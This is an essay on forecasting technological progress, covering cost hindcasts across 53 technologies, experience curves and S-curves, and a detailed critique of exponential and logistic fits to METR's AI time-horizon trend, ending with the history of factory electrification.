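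Suppose a technology's logarithmic cost falls by 0.10 a year, or roughly 10%, and K = 0.15, which are about the values for solar panels. With 30 years of data, the expected fall over the next 20 years is 20 × 0.10 = 2 on the logarithmic scale, or about 7-fold. The variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 400/30) = 0.75, so the standard deviation is 0.87, a factor of 2.4 in either direction. Cost therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling by between 3-fold and 18-fold. This range is wide for a technology with a long and fairly regular record, but nearly all the forecast outcomes are falls in cost.

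The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size because surprises are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so fewer surprises cancel out. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by letting part of each year's surprise carry over into the next, and the predicted errors matched the actual ones well when that part was 63%. In the example, this widens the range from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.2, and raises the chance that the technology is no cheaper after 20 years from about 1% to about 4%. For solar panels themselves, they gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

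The 63% deserves some suspicion because it was chosen to fit the forecast errors. The carry-over measured in the individual records averages only about 25%, and with that value the predicted errors no longer match the actual ones. Still, a single value fit the errors well for forecasts of nearly every length from 1 to 20 years, which was not guaranteed.

Actual progress was slightly slower than the longer forecasts predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, this could easily be chance. Beyond that, there is some evidence of a real slowdown, though from fewer technologies. Forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past yearly changes used for each one from 4 to 16. If technologies often changed pace permanently, adding older data should eventually have made the forecasts worse.

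Expert forecasts have not been clearly better than simple extrapolation. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In *Are we too pessimistic*, Vatankhah Ghadim et al. find that most studies projected renewable energy costs that were too high. Simple extrapolation also makes large errors, but a forecaster can say in advance roughly how large they will be.

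### What a short record can support

Uncertainty about the slope accounts for a share τ/(m + τ) of the total variance. This share is half when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back (τ = m).

AI's records are short. The trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete goes back about seven years, to 2019, and its faster phase began only in 2024. The table shows how much the length of the record matters if K is 0.15 in every case and the carry-over is left out.

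| Years of data | Error factor, 3 years ahead | Share from slope | Error factor, 10 years ahead | Share from slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 50% | 2.7 | 77% |
| 7 | 1.4 | 30% | 2.1 | 59% |
| 30 | 1.3 | 9% | 1.7 | 25% |

A short record hardly affects a three-year forecast, but it seriously weakens a ten-year forecast, where most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. Testing more AI models from the same years wouldn't help much. The slope is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values in the record because the values in between cancel out. More models would reduce measurement error and improve the estimate of K, but a precise estimate of the slope requires more years of data.

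AI's K is probably also much larger than 0.15. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more erratic, and the rate of improvement explains 87% of the variation in K. A task length that doubles every seven months grows by about 1.2 a year on the logarithmic scale. Extending Farmer and Lafond's two fitted curves to that rate gives a K of about 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the curve, so a typical surprise would multiply or divide the result by about 1.8 or 2.5 in a year. These estimates are rough because they go beyond the range of the sample, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year.

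Measuring the AI trend only from 2024 also makes the formula understate the uncertainty. The formula assumes that the forecaster chose the starting year without looking at the results, but people picked 2024 because progress looked faster afterwards, so part of the apparent acceleration may be luck. The hindcasts support using the whole record unless there is independent evidence that something changed.

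### Moore's law and Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's method assumes that cost falls by some percentage a year, whatever anyone does. This is a general version of Moore's law. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed instead that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a rule now called Wright's law or the experience curve. A common interpretation is that workers and engineers learn by doing.

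Nagy and colleagues compared six such formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on yearly production, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

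Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using random walks and 51 of the 53 technologies. Wright's law again predicted slightly better, but with the advantage of actual future production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and forecasts of solar installations have been badly wrong.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially as well. If cumulative production doubles at regular intervals and each doubling cuts cost by the same percentage, cost falls by the same percentage every year. For solar panels, cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year on the logarithmic scale, doubling about every 2.2 years, and each doubling cut the price by 23%. Together these imply a fall of 11.4% a year, almost exactly what Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

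Ups and downs in production don't help much in telling the laws apart either, because cumulative production is a running total and smooths them out. By their formula, if yearly production grows at about 10%, growth in cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as growth in yearly production.

Separating the laws requires a case in which production suddenly speeds up or slows down for reasons other than price. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* describes a study of weapons in the Second World War, when governments bought more because of the fighting rather than because weapons were cheap. Production rose sharply and prices fell, and after the war prices fell more slowly again. This is good evidence that production can drive down cost, although governments at war also spend heavily on research and reorganize whole industries. However, Lafond and colleagues cite research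 that found costs fell exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

Solar power may now provide another test of Wright's law and Moore's law. Installations are falling in 2026, so total capacity is growing by about 18% a year, far below the historical rate. If capacity is a fair stand-in for cumulative production, Wright's law predicts that panel prices will fall by about 6% a year, while Moore's law still predicts about 11%. A year or two of data won't show which law predicts better, because prices also depend on how many factories are competing for too few orders.

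For AI, the difference between the two laws would matter most if spending levelled off. Training compute would then grow by 30 to 50% a year instead of four- or fivefold. If progress depended on cumulative training compute, as Wright's law describes, AI would eventually improve at about a fifth of its present pace, whereas under Moore's law it would improve as fast as before. We can't tell from the historical data which forecast is right, because they include too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially.

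It's also unclear what to count as AI's cumulative production. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, find that reasonable answers to such questions lead to widely different cost forecasts for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. There are two main types, made of different materials in different kinds of factories. If a forecaster puts both on one experience curve, building only the first type lowers the predicted cost of the second too, but if each has its own curve, the second doesn't get cheaper at all. The forecaster must also decide whether Chinese and Western manufacturers learn from each other, and whether experience in installing the machines carries over between countries.

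Someone forecasting AI progress faces similar questions about whether to count training compute, the number of answers models have produced or research spending, and whether to assume that rival companies share what they learn.

### Which technologies have long records

The 53 technologies are not a random sample of everything people have tried to improve. Thirty-nine of the records are classified as chemicals, including two for low-density polyethylene, a common plastic. Only four are for computer or electronic hardware, and none is for software.

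Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics and many other chemicals. If the records had run ten years longer, the extrapolations might have looked much worse.

Long records also count for more, because they allow forecasts from more starting years. The milk record covers 79 years and supplies about 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or one in five. Together with the 40-year records for aluminium and magnesium, it supplies more than a third. (Lafond and colleagues note that the milk figures measure performance rather than cost.) Farmer and Lafond got much the same results when they gave each technology equal weight, and when they dropped about half of the technologies at random, repeating this 10,000 times.

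Those checks can't correct for technologies missing from the data. To qualify for the database that Nagy and colleagues used, a technology needed at least ten years of unbroken cost and production figures and a product that stayed comparable throughout. This rule excludes products that companies gave up in less than ten years. Lafond and colleagues say the records come from published experience curves and warn of "a strong sample bias". Researchers presumably had less reason to publish a curve for something that never got cheaper.

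Dropping 13 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, maize, gas-fired power stations and nuclear power, creates a subtler bias. Farmer and Lafond reasonably excluded them because they were interested in technologies that improve. But they judged which ones were improving from the complete records, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in its early years could not have known to exclude it. The test therefore shows how far to trust a trend in a technology that turned out to keep improving, but is less informative about how often promising technologies stop improving.

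Nuclear power also shows why a single label for a technology can be misleading. Atouife and Jenkins point out that its costs have risen with experience globally, but that South Korea seems to have learned from building reactors. They expect costs to fall mainly for mass-produced goods, like solar panels and batteries. Work that depends on local labour, permits and construction usually improves more slowly. AI may involve both kinds of work, since a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost but has to build each data centre on a particular site.

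### Breaks in the trend

The pace at which a technology improves sometimes changes permanently, which statisticians call a structural break. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately but left them in the data, so any break during a forecast period made the measured errors larger. They concluded that breaks happen, but are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

This is a sensible way to treat breaks when estimating how wrong forecasts are on average. It is less helpful for judging whether a particular technology is about to slow down, because it gives no warning before a break and no estimate of how likely one is. If AI companies ran out of some essential input, the forecast would keep following the earlier trend until the slowdown appeared in the data.

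A newer analysis by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, looks for breaks directly. It divides each technology's growth into an early phase, an accelerating phase and a steady phase. The table shows how often the rate of improvement rose from one phase to the next.

| Change of phase | Cost reduction per doubling of experience rose | Cost reduction per year rose |
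|---|---|---|
| Early to accelerating | 35 of 49 cases | 25 of 51 cases |
| Accelerating to steady | 10 of 17 cases | 6 of 19 cases |

The two columns are compatible because doublings take longer in a mature industry, so costs can fall more with each doubling without falling faster each year. In 13 of 19 cases, yearly cost reduction did not speed up when growth became steady. This fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that their longest forecasts were slightly optimistic, and suggests that a constant yearly rate is a better assumption for ten years than for a technology's whole life. The evidence on the last phase is thin, though, because nearly all of those cases are national records, and yearly cost reduction did speed up in the only two global ones.

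### S-curves for adoption

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) tests forecasts of how widely people adopt a technology, not its cost. It covers 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that their S-shaped adoption curves are remarkably similar. Forecasts from one flexible type of S-curve were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread.

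This seems to contradict the point that early data can't reveal a ceiling, but the forecasts probably draw on what is known about other technologies as well as the early part of a single curve. Farmer and Lafond's method also relies on pooling many short records. But all 120 technologies are mature, so the researchers already knew that each had a ceiling. Anyone who applies such a curve to a technology that is still growing has to assume it will resemble these. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) also identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves.

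### Falling costs and new abilities

Farmer and Lafond's records mostly measure the price of a fixed product, such as a tonne of aluminium. A few products, such as television sets, improved a lot during the period covered, and the data don't adjust for that.

The closest equivalent for AI is the cost of a fixed ability, such as answering a given set of questions to the same standard. The hindcasts are a reasonable guide to how that cost might keep falling, but they don't directly indicate when AI will be able to do something that no model can do now at any price.

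Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that technical performance also tends to grow exponentially, at rates from 3% to 65% a year in the fields that researchers have measured. They attribute part of the difference in rates to how strongly a product's components affect one another. If changing one part of an engine means redesigning five others, progress is slow. Chips that process information are easier to divide into independent parts than machines that carry a lot of power, which helps explain why computing has improved faster than engines.

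A task length that doubles every seven months grows by about 230% a year, far above the top of that range. Either AI is improving faster than any technology in these studies, or task length is a different kind of measure from those engineers use for engines and chips. Either way, the older records contain few close precedents for how long such a pace can last.

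## The METR time-horizon trend: exponential or S-curve

The AI trend forecasters extrapolate most often is the length of software tasks the best models can complete, which METR calls the time horizon. It has grown exponentially or faster for about seven years, but this growth could still be the early part of an S-curve.

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and calculated that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025. Also in February 2026, Anthropic released a model with a time horizon more than three times the ceiling their curve implied. The forecast failed quickly, but that doesn't prove the trend is exponential.

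### How METR computes a time horizon

A two-hour horizon means a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean the model works for two hours on its own, and models typically finish a task several times faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. A computer program scores every attempt.

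METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then ran each AI model on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit each model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%.

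(This formula is itself a logistic curve, but it describes how one model does on tasks of different lengths. Whether horizons follow an S-curve over the years is a separate question.)

The formula is convenient, but it isn't a theory of how models fail, as *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out. In that study, a different formula gave much the same ranking of models on a set of mathematics problems. The 50% is also an average over quite different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

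METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025 the line ran from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Over that period, horizons had doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

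Errors in the horizons themselves have little effect on such a forecast. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would need another 3.3 doublings to reach the same point, which would take just under two years. An error in the doubling time would change the forecast much more.

### Horizons since 2025

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026. The table gives estimates from this set. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

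| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

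(METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. Its data file now puts Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.)

On METR's new task set, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, or about every six and a half months. The doubling time was only 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new tasks account for part of this speed, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. The new set lowered the horizon of the first GPT-4 by 35% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new set better overall, but the change shows that the slope depends on which tasks METR includes.

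If horizons double at the faster pace of once every four months, starting from 12 hours in February 2026, they will reach 167 hours around May 2027, at least a year and a half before the earliest date in Kwa and colleagues' range.

METR has found it hard to keep measuring the trend. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with new tasks, some far longer than any in the original set and some more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding.

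### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's original time-horizon estimates for 15 models, each among the best of its time. The models run from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released on 19 November 2025 and has a horizon of 173 minutes. METR had reported that the inflection point of an S-curve fitted to its data would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

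A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 also implies a ceiling. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. The fitted curve must therefore have been at about 100 to 110 minutes in June, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 to 220 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

The S-curve fitted the 15 models much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The units must be squared minutes, since no horizon in the data reached three hours. Taking square roots gives a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

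Ge and colleagues also had a theory of why growth might flatten. They divide a model's ability into two parts, base ability and reasoning. Base ability comes mostly from training on large amounts of text. Reasoning is the step-by-step working that models have learned to do before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Leaving out constants, they write

time horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

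and let both parts follow S-curves. When they fitted this model, base ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base ability was levelling off. Once reasoning levels off too, progress will stall unless researchers invent something equally important.

They support this with a proof about a simplified model that multiplies several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve levels off, and hardly at all after the last inflection point.

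But the simplified model cannot produce the acceleration that METR measured. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, and when quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. The growth rate of a product of logistic curves must therefore keep falling, whereas METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. The fitted model avoids this because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning model appears. So the proof adds little to the forecast, which depends mainly on whether reasoning is a one-time gain that is nearly used up. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to say whether another breakthrough is likely.

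The S-curve paper also acknowledges other weaknesses. It tests the curves on the same 15 AI models used to fit them, so the errors don't measure how well any of the curves forecasts. Its curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's line, which makes a close fit easier. METR's line also minimizes a different kind of error, so comparing the errors of 27 and 340 isn't fair. The paper calls continued exponential growth plausible and presents the S-curve as an alternative that deserves equal attention.

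The later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a bolder title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. According to its abstract, the goal is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the analysis can't support much more than that.

### Minutes or logarithms

The choice that most affected the S-curve was to fit the horizons themselves, in minutes, rather than their logarithms.

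Suppose a curve is 10% too low for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes in the data that Ge and colleagues used, so the curve misses it by 0.54 minutes, and the squared error is 0.29. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the miss is 17.3 minutes and the squared error is 299, about a thousand times as large. Even if the curve were at twice GPT-4's actual horizon, that miss would add only 29 to the total squared error.

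When fitted in minutes, the best curve is therefore the one that passes closest to the last few models, even if it fits the earlier ones poorly. The horizons of those last few models rose in a nearly straight line. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon grew by 84%, a doubling time of about eight months. An S-curve is almost straight near its inflection point, so it fits these points well.

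On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same for every model. The apparent slowdown after April 2025 was well within the measurement error, and it disappears if the comparison starts two months earlier. The time horizon roughly tripled between February, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 56 minutes, and November. That is a doubling every five and a half months, slightly faster than the long-run trend.

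Statisticians usually take logarithms when measurement errors are proportional to the quantity measured, as METR's are. The confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 81 to 411 minutes. Each extends to roughly half and double the estimate. In minutes, though, the newer model's interval is more than 40 times as wide, so fitting a curve to the raw minutes gives the most weight to the figures with the largest errors. The S-curve typically misses by 5 minutes, far less than the uncertainty in the newest horizons, which suggests that it partly fits noise.

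One drawback of fitting a straight line to the logarithms is that GPT-2 gets as much influence as GPT-5, although GPT-2 could do only tasks that take a person a few seconds. Someone forecasting next year's progress might reasonably care more about recent models. But they would do better to drop the oldest models, or give them less weight, than to use a scale on which the newest few determine almost everything.

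### What later models did

The S-curve was already too low when Ge and colleagues published it. In December 2025 METR had reported a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, above the curve's implied ceiling of 200 to 220 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but is not among their 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, Astral Codex Ten ranked the forecast first in a mock hall of fame for people who saw S-curves too early, ahead of the official forecasts for solar power.

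Some of the gap between Opus 4.6 and the curve comes from METR's new tasks, which raised the estimated horizons of recent models. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to at most 5.7 hours, which is less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6, though just inside that estimate's very wide confidence interval.

METR's original exponential was also too low. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every seven months gives a time horizon of less than three hours in February 2026. The two-part model stays close to that exponential until about July 2026, so it was too low as well.

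Even people who knew the data well expected slower growth. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being below about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra expected the year-end figure to be over 100 hours.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

On a logistic curve, the rate of growth at any moment is

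growth rate = r × (1 − h/C)

where r is the growth rate at the start, h is the current level and C is the ceiling. When h is 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than on an exponential. The table shows what this would look like for a trend that starts with METR's doubling time of 196 days.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 days | 3.6 years |
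| 5% | 206 days | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 218 days | 1.7 years |
| 25% | 261 days | 10 months |
| 50% | 392 days | 0 |

In METR's original data, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 162 to 223 days. A slowdown from 196 to 198 days would be impossible to detect, and even when the trend reached 10% of its ceiling, the doubling time would still be inside the interval. By the time the data clearly showed a slowdown, the inflection point would probably be less than two years away. With a doubling time of four months, a trend at 10% of its ceiling would reach the inflection point in about a year.

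METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve. With data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements lead to very different ceilings. METR also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential does. The data rule out low ceilings, such as three and a half hours, but they can't distinguish a ceiling of a thousand hours from one of a million hours or from no ceiling.

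Ge and colleagues say that the time-horizon data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and METR has little reason to disagree. A good exponential fit is no evidence that growth will continue beyond the next few doublings. To estimate a ceiling, forecasters need other information, such as how long companies can keep raising their spending on computing power.

### Alexander's reply and the Lindy rule

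In his reply in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the best way to predict how long an exponential trend will last is to understand what drives it. For example, an epidemiologist can predict when an epidemic will slow down from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For someone who has no idea what drives AI progress, Alexander recommends the Lindy rule, which holds that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

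The rule follows from assuming that we see the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose the trend is seven years old. If it ends within two years, its total life is less than nine years, so we are more than 7/9 of the way through. The chance that a random moment falls in the last 2/9 of a trend's life is 2/9, or about 22%. In general, the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next x years is x/(a + x).

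Alexander dates the start of the AI trend to 2019 and so estimates a 22% chance that it ends within two years. He argues that critics who are sure AI is about to plateau should either give a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't accept this default estimate.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Training compute has grown rapidly since 2010, and counting from then makes the trend 16 years old in 2026 and the chance 2/18, or 11%. Counting from 2024, when horizons began to grow faster, makes the trend a little over two years old and the chance about 45%. Alexander's wording favours the later date, because he counts the time since the trend last changed shape. But a change of shape can also be another acceleration, so 45% would not be the chance of a slowdown alone.

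Seven more years is also only the median. Alexander at one point describes it as the average, but the average under this rule is infinite because very long lifetimes remain too likely. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years, which is implausibly high. At one doubling every seven months, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 10³² over that period, and models could complete tasks that would take a person far longer than the age of the universe.

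The rule also ignores what people know about causes. By 1976 the airspeed record had been rising for 70 years, so the rule implied a less than 3% chance that the rise would stop within two years, even though faster aircraft plainly lacked customers. For AI, good information exists about data centres, chips and company budgets, and much of it suggests that computing power can keep growing at its current rate for a few years but not for decades. The rule is most useful against people who offer no cause, and Alexander mainly uses it against them. Treating the 22% as a measured probability would be a mistake.

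### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight types of curve by how well they forecast, as the hindcasts for the 53 technologies did. It fits each curve to the AI models released up to a certain date, uses it to predict the following six months, then moves the date forward and repeats. This is a better test than comparing how closely the curves fit past data, because a curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

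Epoch AI compared how well different curves described four measures of AI progress: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines many AI tests, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best across them. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

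WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models on this test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for such conditions. But the scores include only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

Epoch AI's result doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling, because none of the eight curves it tested was an S-curve, and most could only be straight or bend upwards. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues agree that the arrival of reasoning models was the main cause of recent progress, but they differ on how to project it forward. Forecasters who see reasoning as the start of a steeper trend will expect fast growth to continue, while those who see it as a single S-curve will expect growth to fade.

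*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, gives a specific reason why growth might slow. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which still made up a small share of computing budgets. A company that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can quickly raise that tenfold, but one that already spends half can at most double it without a larger total budget. The essay therefore predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. This forecast is better than a fitted ceiling because it names a cause and a date. It hasn't come true so far. METR still found exponential progress on some abilities in November 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to faster progress at Anthropic.

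### What an hour of human work measures

METR has few long tasks. Of the 228 in its January 2026 set, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated times for the rest. Cotra counts 19 software tasks that take longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. That left few tasks hard enough to show how much better the model was than its predecessors, which is why the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

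The length of a task also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems from METR's own software as the staff who maintained the code. Time horizons are closer to what a new hire could do in a given time than to what an experienced employee could.

Such errors mostly affect the level of the trend, not its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. If people's times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, long tasks would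 look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

A harder problem is that an hour of human work is not a natural unit of ability the way a gigajoule is a unit of energy. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI models. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

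Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so part of the rapid growth in those years may come from the scale itself. But the easy stretch can't explain why horizons grew about twelvefold in the next year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, because that growth was beyond it.

The scale could also overstate growth. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one small error, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. A project that takes one person a year may be mostly a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, a group of AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any length, and the measured horizon would rise sharply without a similar jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a large project well is itself a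 long task. Even so, a straight line on METR's chart need not correspond to steady growth in anything else.

### Scores that have to flatten

Percentage scores flatten near 100% even when ability rises steadily. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If ability rises by one unit a year, the score on questions of a given difficulty might go from 27% to 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98%, with the yearly gain shrinking from 23 points to 3.

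FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly this can happen. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, leaving at most 2.4 points to gain.

Statisticians can partly correct for the maximum score on each test by combining easy and hard tests on one scale, as Epoch AI does, but they need new questions that the best models still get wrong. One advantage of METR's time horizon is that it has no maximum. METR can still run out of hard tasks, but then the confidence interval becomes very wide rather than the trend flattening.

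Automatically scored tests also leave out a lot of work. As part of its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so METR's original tasks may show progress where it is fastest. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse on "messier" tasks, though performance on those was improving at a similar rate.

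Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. Extrapolating METR's chart to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, but Naam's figures put the horizon for real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is partly due to how the horizon is defined. Readers objected that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible, and if more than a fifth of them were, even a perfect model could not succeed 80% of the time. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Impossible tasks could slow that growth too, because a horizon at 80% reliability barely increases once the only remaining failures are on tasks that no model could complete.

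## Electricity: history as a guide to adoption

An AI model that can complete a task in a test does not affect the economy until people use it for real work, which can take much longer than building the model. Electricity is the usual example. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and it was probably first used to run factory machines a year later, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s.

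The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). Companies had spent heavily on computers with little visible result, and the economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. Only 3% of American homes had electric light by then, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

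### One big motor in place of the steam engine

A steam-powered factory typically had a single engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine it drove stopped.

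The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one motor could drive more than a thousand looms. Mills some distance from a river benefited because wires could bring them cheap water power, but the factory floor stayed the same.

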